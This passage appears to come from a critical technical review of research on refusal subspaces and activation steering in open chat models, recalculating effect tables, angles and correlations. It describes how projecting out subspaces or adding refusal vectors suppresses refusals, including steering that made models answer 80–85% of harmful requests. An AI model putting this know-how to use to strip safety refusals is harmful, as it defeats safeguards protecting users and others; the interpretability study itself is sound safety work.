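The angles suggest why. At layer −8 in Llama, every category has a direction within 10 degrees of the decision subspace. If this direction is roughly the same for all categories, it would contribute about 0.5 to their raw overlap, and residualisation would remove much of that contribution. In Gemma and Mistral, the leading components of most categories are further from the decision subspace, so residualisation removes less.

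Residualisation can even make two categories more alike. Suppose the contrast vectors of one category vary most along e₁, then e₃, then e₄, while those of another vary only along e₃ and e₄. Their raw two-dimensional subspaces share only e₃, so the overlap is 0.5. If e₁ lies in the decision subspace, residualisation removes it. The first category's top two components are then e₃ and e₄, and the overlap rises to 1. This is a reason to report both the raw and the residualised overlap.

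### How many dimensions to keep

Sharma and colleagues tested behaviour subspaces of one, two and three dimensions at layer −8 of Gemma-2-9B. They projected out each subspace and measured the average size of the change in the decision margin.

| Dimensions | Change on the same category | Change on other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 nats | 1.2 nats | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 nats | 3.8 nats | 1.13 |
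| 3 | 4.2 nats | 5.1 nats | 0.82 |

The decision subspace has two dimensions, a compromise between selectivity and strength. A single dimension was the most selective but had a weak effect, and adding a third increased only the effect on other categories.

They conclude that one dimension isn't enough to represent a category. The test doesn't establish this, because it used only components of centred data. A single direction that kept the average contrast might have had a stronger effect. Wang and colleagues found that one direction was enough to control ordinary safety refusals. The test also covered only one layer of one model.

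The average overlap changed by less than 0.1 in each model when the size of the decision subspace was varied by removing between one and four components, as the earlier table shows. The correlation between overlap and the effects of interventions on other categories changed much more in two of the models. In Llama, it fell from 0.54 with one component removed to 0.43 with two and 0.02 with four. In Mistral, it fell from 0.23 to −0.04, while in Gemma it stayed between 0.09 and 0.16.

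Sharma and colleagues cite this correlation as one reason for removing two components. Choosing a setting partly because it strengthens a relationship makes the relationship look more robust than it is, although they didn't choose the most favourable number of components for Llama or Mistral. In a new study, it would be safer to choose that number in advance, using the correlations with the margin on validation requests.

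### How stable the subspaces are

A subspace estimated from 60 requests depends partly on which requests are used. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues used the bootstrap, which draws new training sets at random from the original, allowing repeats. They repeated the whole procedure on each new set and measured how much the resulting category subspaces overlapped, on a scale where a perfectly stable method would score 1.

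At layer −8, the average overlap was 0.686 in Llama, 0.402 in Gemma and 0.331 in Mistral. An overlap of 0.331 means that two estimates of the same category share, on average, only a third of their squared length. Sharma and colleagues call the subspaces highly reproducible because these values are hundreds of times above chance (the lowest ratio is 663 in their text and 707 in their table), but random planes are the wrong comparison for this purpose.

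It is more useful to compare these values with the overlap between different categories at the same layer.

| Model | Same category, resampled requests | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.686 | 0.538 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.402 | 0.306 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.331 | 0.306 |

In Mistral, the original estimate for a category is barely more similar to a bootstrap estimate for the same category than to the estimates for other categories, so differences between pairs of categories could be mostly noise. The bootstrap may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a resample of 60 requests contains only about 38 different ones. Even so, a researcher would need more requests before relying on the overlap between two particular categories in Mistral or Gemma.

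The instability probably comes from components that explain similar amounts of variance, as Sharma and colleagues point out for single directions. When the first two components are nearly tied, a small change in the data can swap them. Keeping both solves that problem, but the plane they span is unstable for the same reason if the second and third are nearly tied. Plotting the variance explained by each category's components shows whether it drops clearly after the second.

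Noise also tends to make the angles larger. If a poorly estimated component replaces one that lies near the decision subspace, the angle moves towards the chance level of nearly 90 degrees. Mistral's angles could be large partly because the estimates are noisy, not only because the categories are far from the decision subspace. Repeating the bootstrap for the angles, and recomputing the decision subspace for each resample, would give a range for each angle. Two categories whose ranges overlap heavily shouldn't be ranked by their angles.

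## Why an intervention near the decision changes many answers

A small angle between a behaviour subspace and the directions that track the decision margin doesn't explain why projecting out that subspace should change the margin on other kinds of request. Sharma and colleagues support their proposal with experiments rather than a derivation. A short calculation, which isn't in their paper, gives a reason to expect the effect and shows what the angle doesn't measure.

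### A first-order estimate

Treat the margin μ as a function of the activation h at the layer of the intervention. The function includes everything that later layers do with h. To keep the calculation simple, suppose the intervention changes only the last prompt token. The gradient

g = ∂μ / ∂h

gives the rate at which the margin changes with each coordinate of h. For a small change Δh,

μ(h + Δh) − μ(h) ≈ g·Δh

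Now let b₁, b₂ and so on be perpendicular unit vectors that span the behaviour subspace. Sharma and colleagues multiply their projection by a strength a between 0 and 1:

h' = h − a Σⱼ (bⱼ·h) bⱼ

A strength of 1 removes everything that lies in the subspace, and a strength of 0.5 removes half of it. Putting this change into the approximation gives

change in margin ≈ −a Σⱼ (g·bⱼ)(bⱼ·h)

Each direction therefore contributes the product of two numbers. The sensitivity, g·bⱼ, is how many nats the margin changes per unit of movement along bⱼ. The reading, bⱼ·h, is how far the activation lies along bⱼ, and so how much there is to remove.

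Other work on steering uses the same kind of approximation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the scores of all possible next tokens at once. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses it only as motivation for choosing quantities that might predict side effects, and relies on experiments to find out which ones do. The estimate for the decision margin should likewise be treated as motivation and tested by experiment.

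### What the angle leaves out

The angle to the decision subspace is a substitute for the sensitivity only. It contains no information about the reading.

Suppose g has length 1, so the sensitivity is the cosine of the angle between g and b. A direction 60 degrees from g has a sensitivity of 0.5. If the reading along it is 14, projecting it out changes the margin by −0.5 × 14 = −7 nats. A direction better aligned with g, at 26 degrees, has a sensitivity of 0.9. If the reading along it is only 0.5, projecting it out changes the margin by −0.9 × 0.5 = −0.45 nats, about a fifteenth as much.

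The angle is an imperfect substitute even for the sensitivity, because Sharma and colleagues chose the decision subspace by correlation. A direction can correlate with the margin without affecting it, just as a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Researchers can compute g itself with one backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust weights. Lee, Breck and Arditi did something similar when they traced the refusal direction back to earlier features.

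The angle also does not indicate the sign of the effect. Projecting out a direction lowers the margin if the sensitivity and the reading have the same sign, and raises it if they have opposite signs. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, removing the copyright subspace made refusal more likely. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this subspace helps the model distinguish borderline requests from forbidden ones, so the model becomes more cautious without it. That is possible, but the increase alone is weak evidence for it, because refusal could also have become more likely if the activations had a component in the subspace that favoured compliance.

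The effects of the two dimensions in a two-dimensional subspace can also cancel. If one adds 3 nats to the margin and the other subtracts 3, removing both leaves the margin roughly unchanged, even if both lie close to the decision subspace.

### Why unrelated requests can shift together

Sharma and colleagues compute their behaviour subspaces from centred contrast vectors, but they project these subspaces out of whole activations. A whole activation includes whatever the prompts have in common, such as the template and the instruction to write a label.

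Let m be the average activation over all the test prompts. For a single direction at full strength, the estimate splits into two parts:

change in margin ≈ −(g·b)(b·m) − (g·b)(b·(h − m))

The part containing b·m is roughly the same for every prompt if g is. If the sensitivity is 0.5 and the readings range from 13 to 15 with an average of 14, every margin falls by between 6.5 and 7.5 nats. The margins for requests about song lyrics and violence would fall by nearly the same amount, even if the model represented the two topics in completely different ways.

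We should therefore expect prompts that share a template to shift by similar amounts regardless of topic. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for requests against platform policy lowered the average margin by 6.7 to 8.7 nats in each of the five categories. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a related result for activation addition. If the probability of a concept is a logistic function of the activation, adding a vector changes the log-odds by an amount that depends on the vector's strength but not on the starting activation.

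Ordinary conversations also share template tokens, and these tokens seem to matter for safety. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the information separating harmful from harmless content was concentrated in the tokens that open the assistant's turn, rather than in the words the model generates. An intervention at those tokens acts at the same place in every conversation.

To check how much of a side effect comes from this common part, one can set the reading along b to its average value, b·m, instead of zero, much as Siu and colleagues did with the average for harmless requests. In the example above, a prompt with a reading of 14.6 would shift by −7.3 nats under ordinary projection but only −0.3 under this version. If the side effects nearly disappear, they came mostly from removing something that all the prompts share, and are poor evidence that the behaviours themselves depend on each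 other.

### Why the effects are asymmetric

The estimate can explain why removing subspace A affects behaviour B more than removing B affects A, because the sensitivity and the reading both depend on which subspace the change comes from. The overlap between the two subspaces is the same in both directions, so it can't account for the difference.

Suppose the −7 nat direction belongs to policy requests, the −0.45 nat direction belongs to harmful requests, and a shared template gives all the prompts similar activations. Projecting out the policy direction then lowers the margin on harmful requests by about 7 nats, but projecting out the harmful direction lowers the margin on policy requests by only about 0.45 nats. The actual figures in Gemma-2-9B were 6.71 and 0.21 nats. A difference this large can arise without one behaviour controlling the other.

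### The paths that carry a steering vector

The estimate reduces all the later layers to a single gradient. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied what happens inside those layers. They steered refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B by adding or subtracting a difference-in-means vector at every token, and compared each steered run with an unsteered run on the same text.

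They treated the model as a network of connections, each leading from one component's output to a later component's input. For each connection, they estimated how much the change it carried pushed the model from its unsteered next token towards its steered one. They then let only the most important connections carry the change and held the rest at their unsteered values. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect on next-token scores.

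An attention head uses quantities called queries and keys to set its attention pattern, which is the weight each token gives to itself and to each earlier token. It uses values to determine what information it copies from those tokens. The most important connections led mainly to values, to MLPs and to the final step that scores the next token. Almost none led to queries or keys.

Cheng and colleagues confirmed this by blocking one path at a time. With nothing blocked, models steered away from refusal gave unsafe answers to 80–85% of harmful requests, and models steered towards refusal answered at most 3% of harmless requests. The table shows how much blocking each path reduced steering's success rate, averaged over the three models and both kinds of request.

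| What the researchers blocked | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Changes in attention patterns | 8.83 |
| All changes in attention values | 64.00 |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to the values | 47.00 |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to the MLPs | 45.17 |

Freezing the attention patterns caused a loss of at most 15 points in any of the six tests, whereas freezing the values caused a loss of at least 47. So steering changed what the heads copied much more than where they copied it from. The losses in the table can't be added, because blocking one path also changes what reaches the others.

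Part of the reason is that a head's attention weights always sum to 1. Suppose a head converts the steering vector into some vector w and gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Since the steering vector is present at both tokens, the head adds 0.7w + 0.3w = w. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it would still add w. The steering vector's direct contribution therefore has the same direction whatever the attention pattern, and only its size varies somewhat, because the model rescales each activation before attention.

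That contribution also has the same direction for every prompt, which is another reason to expect steering to affect unrelated requests. But this argument holds only for activation addition. Projecting a direction out removes a different amount at each token, so the attention pattern could matter more.

Cheng and colleagues also converted the contributions of individual heads into next-word scores. In Gemma, several heads raised the scores of words such as "forbidding" and "safety". Another head had the opposite effect, removing concepts related to harm, so the effects of steering can partly cancel each other inside the model.

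The experiment also included two more refusal vectors, trained by different methods. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their important connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Each vector also kept most of its effect when it could act only through connections chosen for another vector.

This result makes sense under the first-order estimate, because only the component of a vector along g affects the margin. Suppose two unit vectors each have a cosine of 0.32 with g, and their remaining components are perpendicular to each other. The two vectors then have a cosine of about 0.1 with each other, but adding either one would change the margin by the same amount.

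Cheng and colleagues explain little about what the MLPs compute, although blocking the vector's direct contribution to the MLPs did nearly as much damage as blocking its direct contribution to the values. They also studied only refusal, at one layer per model. They didn't test whether vectors for honesty or tone pass through the same connections, and predicting side effects would require knowing this.

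### How one token can change a whole answer

A language model writes one token at a time and treats what it has already written as part of its input. The probability of an answer y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a prompt x is

P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Changing the first token changes what every later token is conditioned on. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the time after a refusal opening, but only 3% after a compliant one. If the log-odds of a refusal opening are +2, the model opens this way 88% of the time and refuses 87% of the time overall. Steering that lowers the log-odds to −2 reduces refusal openings to 12% and overall refusals to 14%. The refusal rate falls this much even if the steering has no effect after the first token.

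Safety training seems to make the first few tokens of an answer particularly influential. Qi and colleagues found that standard training often concentrates its effect there, as *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) notes. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation: once an answer has begun as a refusal, the model can already predict much of the rest, so the later tokens of a training example teach it little. Training therefore mostly changes how the model begins an answer and does less to make it switch to refusing once it has started complying.

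The decisive token isn't always the first. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a study in which the first refusal token typically came within the first 20 tokens of the answer. When Cheng and colleagues trained their two additional vectors, training on the first 64 tokens of each answer worked much better than training on all 512. They attribute this to refusal appearing early.

This concentration isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measures how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. With a staged training order, the average reduction at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. A model trained this way should depend less on how its answer opens, because it is less likely to continue an unsafe answer once it has begun one.

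The decision margin compares only the labels at the start of the answer, so it doesn't measure this later process. In an ordinary conversation, a shift of 2 nats could change the whole answer if it changes the opening, or have no lasting effect if the model later corrects itself.

### Refusal and compliance basins

One token can also be enough when researchers steer the activation directly. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found this for refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They propose that activation space contains basins, regions where later layers draw nearby activations together.

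To find the basins, researchers gradually rotated an activation at constant length and passed each rotated version through several layers. If a small rotation hardly changed the output, the layers were compressing that region, as they would inside a basin, while a rapid change marked a boundary. Activations from real text usually had a boundary between them, whereas artificial activations with similar statistics tended to share a single basin.

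Finlayson and colleagues looked along the difference-in-means refusal direction at each token of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers. When the model complied, its activations lay in one basin, and many tokens had a second, shallower basin in the direction of refusal. When it refused, the shallower basin was in the direction of compliance.

They next asked the model why the sky is blue, and moved only the activation at the first answer token into the refusal basin. The model refused. The later tokens, which they did not steer, also tended to fall in the refusal basin. The push was stronger than researchers normally use when they steer every token.

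After the first token, the model could have continued the refusal because of the words it had already written, or because attention still had access to the steered activation at that token. Giving an unsteered model the same opening words would help distinguish these explanations. If its activations also fell in the refusal basin, the words alone would be enough to sustain the refusal.

The refusal result is also only a case study of one harmless and one harmful request, and Finlayson and colleagues don't report how often steering one token works. In a larger test, they steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, either with a single tuned strength or by moving each activation to the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. On text from a source they hadn't used for tuning, 74.81% of tokens were Chinese with the tuned strength and 77.94% with the basin method. This supports the idea that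 basins affect what the model writes, but the improvement is small and may not apply to refusal.

### Where the estimate should fail

If activation space has basins, a gradient measured inside one poorly predicts what happens when steering pushes an activation out of it. More generally, the first-order estimate assumes that g stays the same throughout the intervention. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that the terms such an approximation omits grow with the square of the change. Doubling a small intervention should therefore roughly double its effect but quadruple the estimate's error.

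Sharma and colleagues tested this directly by removing the subspace for deceptive or malicious requests at layer −8 with different projection strengths. They also tried removing only its private part, which is what remains without the directions it shares with the subspace for sexual content. The table shows the size of the change in the margin, in nats.

| Strength a | Gemma-2-9B, whole subspace | Gemma-2-9B, private part | Llama-3-8B, whole subspace |
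|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.84 | 1.60 |
| 1.00 | 3.26 | 1.14 | 2.20 |

If the estimate were exact, the effect in each column would grow tenfold from top to bottom. The private part in Gemma comes close, and the whole subspace in Llama grows about thirteenfold, but the whole subspace in Gemma grows about 36-fold. Extrapolating from a strength of 0.1 would predict a change of 0.9 nats at full strength, less than a third of the actual change. The full-strength effects here are about half as large as in Sharma and colleagues' main results, or smaller, so the two sets of results may come from different versions of the subspace.

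When steering is used for other purposes, its effect can change even more sharply with strength. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studies vectors that make a model perform a particular task. A vector as large as the difference that the task normally makes to the activation had almost no effect. The much larger vector that researchers usually use did change the answer. In Llama, equally large vectors in other directions didn't change it, so size alone wasn't the cause.

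Later layers can produce this pattern if they correct small changes better than large ones. Suppose they can fully restore up to 5 units along b, and each unit they fail to restore lowers the margin by 0.5 nats. The gradient along b is then zero, so the estimate predicts no change. But removing 14 units leaves 9 missing and lowers the margin by 4.5 nats. A test that removed 5 units or fewer would miss this side effect. Correction that is proportional to the change doesn't cause this error, because g already includes the response of every later layer to a small change. If later layers always restored half of whatever an intervention removed, g would be half as large and the estimate would still be accurate.

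Very strong steering can instead make the estimate too large. Before each attention and MLP step, the model rescales the activation to a roughly standard size. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the model rescales it to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). Adding 10 to the first coordinate gives (13, 4), or about (0.96, 0.29) after rescaling. Adding another 90 gives about (1.00, 0.04). The second addition was nine times as large as the first but barely increased the rescaled first coordinate. Rescaling also shrank the second coordinate nearly to zero, even though the steering was perpendicular to it, so strong steering can suppress unrelated information.

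A first-order estimate should work better for the decision margin than for the probability of a single refusal word. This expectation is based on a simplified model in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026), in which no further layers follow the steered activation. In that model, the log-odds between any two tokens change in exact proportion to the steering strength, but the probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls as probability concentrates on a few tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on 11 language models.

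When an intervention is too large for one gradient, researchers can average the gradient along the way:

μ(h + Δh) − μ(h) = Δh · (average of g on the straight line from h to h + Δh)

This equation is exact if the margin changes smoothly. It divides the total change among the directions in a subspace, so a researcher can find out which one caused most of a side effect. It can't replace a measurement, because it requires running the model at each intermediate strength. Cheng and colleagues used a ten-step version to rank connections.

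## Testing whether the angle predicts the spread

The first-order estimate gives a reason to expect wide effects from an intervention near the decision subspace, but also several reasons why the angle might not predict them. Sharma and colleagues published both the angles and the effects for three models. Comparing the two supports their proposal less strongly than their summary suggests.

### The experiment

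Sharma and colleagues tested six open chat models. They give full tables for Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and mostly plots for Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. For each of five request categories, they projected the category's two-dimensional behaviour subspace out of the activations at layer −8, at full strength. They then compared the average decision margin on new requests with and without the intervention.

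The self-effect is the change on the category whose subspace was removed, and the cross-effects are the changes on the other four categories. Each average comes from only 20 requests, and the tables have no error bars.

Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment on what they call the jailbreak dataset, the eight categories in Arditi and colleagues' collection that come from public safety tests and have at least 40 requests each. They also tested sycophancy about geography, history, mathematics, science and matters of opinion. For sycophancy, the margin compares a label for the sycophantic response with a label for the alternative.

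As a control, they removed random planes instead of the behaviour subspaces, using 15 planes at each of the last 12 layers. Removing the random planes changed the margin by 0.013 to 0.025 nats on average. The self-effects of the real subspaces were 147 times as large in Mistral, 198 times in Gemma and 319 times in Llama. The ratio varied a lot between layers, from 11 to 366 in Mistral.

This rules out the possibility that removing any two dimensions would disturb the decision. But the test is easy to pass, because a random plane in a space of 4,096 dimensions holds on average only 2/4,096 of an activation's squared length. Removing it takes away a piece about 2% as long as the activation. The behaviour subspaces probably hold much more, since they consist of the directions along which the contrast vectors vary most. A stricter control would remove planes that hold as much of the activation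 as the behaviour subspaces do but come from a contrast unrelated to refusal.

### What removing each subspace did

The table shows the change in Gemma-2-9B's decision margin, in nats. Each row is one intervention, and each column is the category on which Sharma and colleagues measured its effect. Negative numbers mean refusal became less likely.

| Subspace removed | Harmful | Copyright | Deceptive or malicious | Sexual content | Against policy |
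|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |
| Deceptive or malicious | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
| Sexual content | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Against policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |

In most rows, the other categories changed about as much as the one Sharma and colleagues targeted. Over the last 12 layers, the average cross-effect was 91% of the average self-effect in Llama, 94% in Gemma and 96% in Mistral.

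Sharma and colleagues also point out that the largest of the four cross-effects is, on average, at least as large as the self-effect. This comparison is less informative, because the largest of four similar numbers will usually exceed a fifth by chance.

The numbers within each row are also very similar. A recalculation from the table shows that differences between rows account for 99% of the variation among its 25 entries. Knowing which subspace was removed is therefore almost enough to predict an entry, whatever category of request was tested.

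This gives a simple explanation for the 32-fold asymmetry between the policy and harmful subspaces (6.71 nats one way and 0.21 the other). Removing the harmful subspace had little effect on anything, including harmful requests, where the margin fell by only 0.47. Sharma and colleagues instead describe categories such as policy as upstream control points whose effects spread to the others.

We can allow for this by dividing each cross-effect by the self-effect of the same intervention. Removing the policy subspace affected harmful requests 82% as much as policy requests (6.71/8.17). Removing the harmful subspace affected policy requests 45% as much as harmful requests (0.21/0.47). These ratios differ by less than a factor of two. Most of the asymmetry comes from one intervention being stronger than the other, so it isn't good evidence that refusals on policy grounds control refusals of harmful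 requests.

The same pattern is stronger in Mistral. Removing the policy or sexual content subspace lowered the margin by 14.7 to 17.7 nats in every category, while removing any of the other three changed it by at most 1.7 nats. A fall of 15 nats divides the odds of REFUSE over COMPLY by more than 3 million. Sharma and colleagues report neither the labels' combined probability nor the margins before the intervention, so it is unclear whether the model was still writing the labels after changes this large.

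In Llama, all 25 changes in the margin were negative, between −1.3 and −5.1 nats. Whichever subspace was removed, the margin fell most on harmful requests and least on copyright requests. The category tested accounts for 60% of the variation and the subspace removed for 31%, so at most 9% could depend on how a particular pair of categories is related.

### How stable the strong and weak categories are

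A category's effect may be strong in one test and weak in another. In Gemma, removing the deceptive subspace raised the margin on deceptive requests by 0.98 nats at layer −12, but lowered it by 7.86 at layer −8 and by 20.17 at layer −2. Removing the harmful subspace lowered the margin on harmful requests by 0.47 at layer −8 and raised it by 2.53 at layer −6.

The results also depend on the prompts. In the table above, removing Gemma's subspace for sexual content made refusal slightly more likely in every category. In the jailbreak dataset, removing the subspace for sexual content from the same layer of the same model lowered the margin by 3.7 to 4.2 nats in all eight categories. In Mistral, the self-effect for sexual content was −17.27 with one set of requests and −0.70 with the other. A behaviour subspace therefore describes a set of prompts at one layer, and we shouldn't assume that it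 describes how the model handles the topic in general.

The pattern of nearly constant rows did replicate. In Gemma, removing the violence subspace lowered the margin by 2.5 to 2.9 nats across the eight categories of the jailbreak dataset, and removing the cybercrime subspace lowered it by 1.2 to 1.6. The pattern was weaker for sycophancy. For example, removing Mistral's mathematics subspace lowered the margin by 9.7 nats on geography but 5.5 on matters of opinion.

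### Does overlap predict the effects?

Sharma and colleagues' main claim is that cross-effects should be larger when the categories' subspaces overlap and when the removed subspace lies at a small angle to the decision subspace. They find that strong effects occur mainly when both conditions hold.

To test the first part, they compared the residualised overlap between each pair of categories with the size of the cross-effect, over the last 12 layers. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if pairs with more overlap always have larger effects and −1 if they always have smaller ones.

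| Model | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.464 | 0.36 to 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.163 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.309 | 0.19 to 0.43 |
| All three, normalised within each model | 0.237 | 0.18 to 0.30 |

The pooled value of 0.237 is positive but small. Squaring it gives 0.056, so the pairs' ranks by overlap account for only about 6% of the variation in the ranks of the effects.

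The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the data points are far from independent. Five categories give 20 directed pairs per layer, which makes 720 points across 12 layers in each of three models (the text of the paper gives 960, but its table gives 720). Both directions of a pair have the same overlap, neighbouring layers have similar activations, and all 20 effects at a layer come from five interventions.

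The ordinary correlation across all layers in the larger models was about 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 for Gemma-3-27B. Sharma and colleagues describe the trend in Mistral-Small-24B as qualitatively different. They conclude that overlap alone does not predict how strong an effect will be.

The nearly constant rows suggest why. Overlap is a property of a pair of categories, so it can help predict which categories an intervention will affect most. But in Gemma and Mistral, an intervention at layer −8 affects all categories by nearly the same amount, so there is almost no variation for overlap to predict.

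Individual pairs in Gemma confirm this. The largest cross-effect in the table, −8.73 nats, comes from removing the policy subspace and measuring the margin on copyright requests, although the two categories overlap by only 0.17. The deceptive subspace overlaps even less with the harmful one (0.09), but removing it lowered the margin on harmful requests by 6.99 nats. Sharma and colleagues give harmful and copyright as an example of low overlap (0.20) and weak effects, but the 0.23-nat change they cite is the effect of removing the harmful subspace. Removing the copyright subspace changed the margin on harmful requests by 2.85 nats.

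Removing only the private part of Gemma's deceptive subspace was no more selective than removing all of it, although it should have been if shared directions carried the side effects. Removing the private part changed the margin by 1.14 nats on deceptive requests and 1.19 on the most affected other category. Removing the whole subspace changed it by 3.26 and 3.33. This is only one subspace, and its private part could still have been shared with a third category. But the result fits a simpler explanation, in which anything that changes the margin on one category changes it on all of them.

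### Does the angle predict the effects?

The second part of the claim can explain a constant row, because the angle depends only on which subspace is removed, not on the pair of categories. Removing a category's subspace should affect everything if it is near the decision subspace and have little effect if it is distant.

Sharma and colleagues print the angles and the cross-effects in separate tables and don't calculate a correlation between them at layer −8. The next table is a recalculation that combines them. For each category, it gives the smaller principal angle to the decision subspace, then the mean absolute value of the four cross-effects in nats.

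| Subspace removed | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 37.2°, 3.15 | 71.6°, 1.54 | 9.6°, 2.55 |
| Against policy | 49.0°, 7.76 | 64.5°, 15.24 | 5.9°, 2.56 |
| Harmful | 57.2°, 0.27 | 72.8°, 0.22 | 10.0°, 3.26 |
| Deceptive or malicious | 75.2°, 7.41 | 34.9°, 0.48 | 7.0°, 3.75 |
| Sexual content | 79.7°, 0.84 | 56.4°, 16.81 | 5.9°, 3.21 |

The angle predicts some of these effects badly. Gemma's deceptive subspace is 75 degrees from the decision subspace, but removing it had almost the largest effect on other categories. The copyright subspace is at about half that angle, but removing it had less than half the effect. In Mistral, the deceptive subspace is by far the closest to the decision subspace, at 34.9 degrees, yet removing it moved the other categories by only 0.48 nats. The two subspaces whose removal had very large effects are farther away, at 56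 and 65 degrees.

If the proposal were right, smaller angles would go with larger effects, and the rank correlation between angle and effect would be close to −1. It is −0.3 in Gemma, −0.4 in Mistral and about +0.2 in Llama. These values are very uncertain because each comes from only five points, and with so few, only a perfect ordering is statistically significant at the 5% level. Llama's value is especially uninformative because its five angles are within about 4 degrees of one another.

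Comparing the models doesn't support the proposal either. All five of Llama's subspaces are within 10 degrees of the decision subspace, but its average cross-effect at this layer is the smallest of the three, at 3.07 nats compared with 3.89 in Gemma and 6.86 in Mistral. This is weaker evidence than a comparison within one model, because a nat may not be an equally large change in every model.

The first-order estimate offers a natural explanation for the failures, because in it the effect depends on both a direction's angle and how far the activations lie along that direction. If the angle measured sensitivity perfectly and only the closest direction in each subspace counted, Gemma's activations would have to lie about seven times as far along the deceptive direction as along the copyright direction to produce these effects. That is possible, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how far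 the activations lie along either direction. The failures could also occur because the decision subspace, which they chose by correlation, misses directions that affect the decision.

The jailbreak and sycophancy experiments allow six more tests. The table shows recalculated rank correlations between the size of a category's cross-effects and two predictors: its smaller angle to the decision subspace, and its average residualised overlap with the other categories. If the proposal is right, the correlations should be negative for the angle and positive for the overlap.

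| Prompts | Model | Angle | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, five categories | Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 | +0.50 |
| | Llama-3-8B | +0.15 | +0.41 |
| | Mistral-7B | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Jailbreak dataset, eight categories | Gemma-2-9B | −0.46 | −0.35 |
| | Llama-3-8B | +0.31 | +0.19 |
| | Mistral-7B | +0.61 | −0.33 |
| Sycophancy, five areas | Gemma-2-9B | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| | Llama-3-8B | −0.87 | +0.40 |
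| | Mistral-7B | −0.50 | −0.30 |

Six of the nine correlations for the angle have the predicted sign. Nine coin tosses would give at least six heads about a quarter of the time. For overlap, five of the nine correlations have the predicted sign.

The strongest correlation, −0.87, is for sycophancy in Llama, where subspaces closer to the decision subspace moved other areas more, as Sharma and colleagues would expect. The mathematics and science subspaces, 8 to 11 degrees from the decision subspace, moved other areas by more than 6 nats. Geography and history, both at 16.8 degrees, moved them by about 3.3, and matters of opinion, at 31.6 degrees, by 1.5. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this negative would occur about once in 30 tries, but this is the strongest of nine results. The jailbreak dataset also has a clear counterexample. Gemma's subspace for non-violent crimes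 is the closest of the eight to the decision subspace, at 10.1 degrees, but it moved the other categories by just 0.61 nats, while the subspace for sexual content, at 44.2 degrees, moved them by 3.83.

For sexual content, the difference in results between the two sets of refusal prompts does fit the proposal. In all three models, the set that gave the smaller angle also gave the larger cross-effects. In Gemma, for example, the angle was 79.7 degrees with one set and 44.2 with the other, and the average cross-effect rose from 0.84 to 3.83 nats. This is some of the better evidence that the angle predicts the spread, although the two sets also differ in source and number of requests.

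These results don't rule out a modest relationship. If the true correlation were −0.3, an experiment would need about 85 independent categories to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and no model here has more than eight in one experiment. The tables therefore can't establish that the angle predicts the spread, and anyone relying on the angle for a single category could be badly wrong.

### Why the plots look more convincing

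Sharma and colleagues support the second part of their claim with plots in which each point is one category at one layer. This gives them many more points, but it mixes differences between layers with differences between categories. For example, every category might be 70 degrees from the decision subspace and move the others by 1 nat at an early layer, then be at 30 degrees and move them by 6 nats at a later layer. A plot of both layers would show a strong relationship between angle and effect. But the categories would be identical within each layer, so a researcher could use the angle to decide which layer to avoid but not which category.

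Effects vary greatly with depth. In Gemma, the average cross-effect was 0.83 nats at layer −12, 3.89 at layer −8 and 7.88 at layer −4. In Mistral, it was 4.07, 6.86 and 1.12 at the same layers. The simplest way to separate the two questions would be to calculate the correlation at each layer and look at the typical value.

The appendix on the larger models also contains conflicting results. One plot compares the average of a category's two principal angles with its average effect on the other categories. Sharma and colleagues write that larger angles go with stronger effects in several models, especially Llama, and conclude that the effects arise from misalignment with the decision subspace. A later plot groups pairs of categories by overlap and angle, and they find the strongest effects where overlap is high and the angle is small. They treat both plots as support for their framework and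 don't reconcile them.

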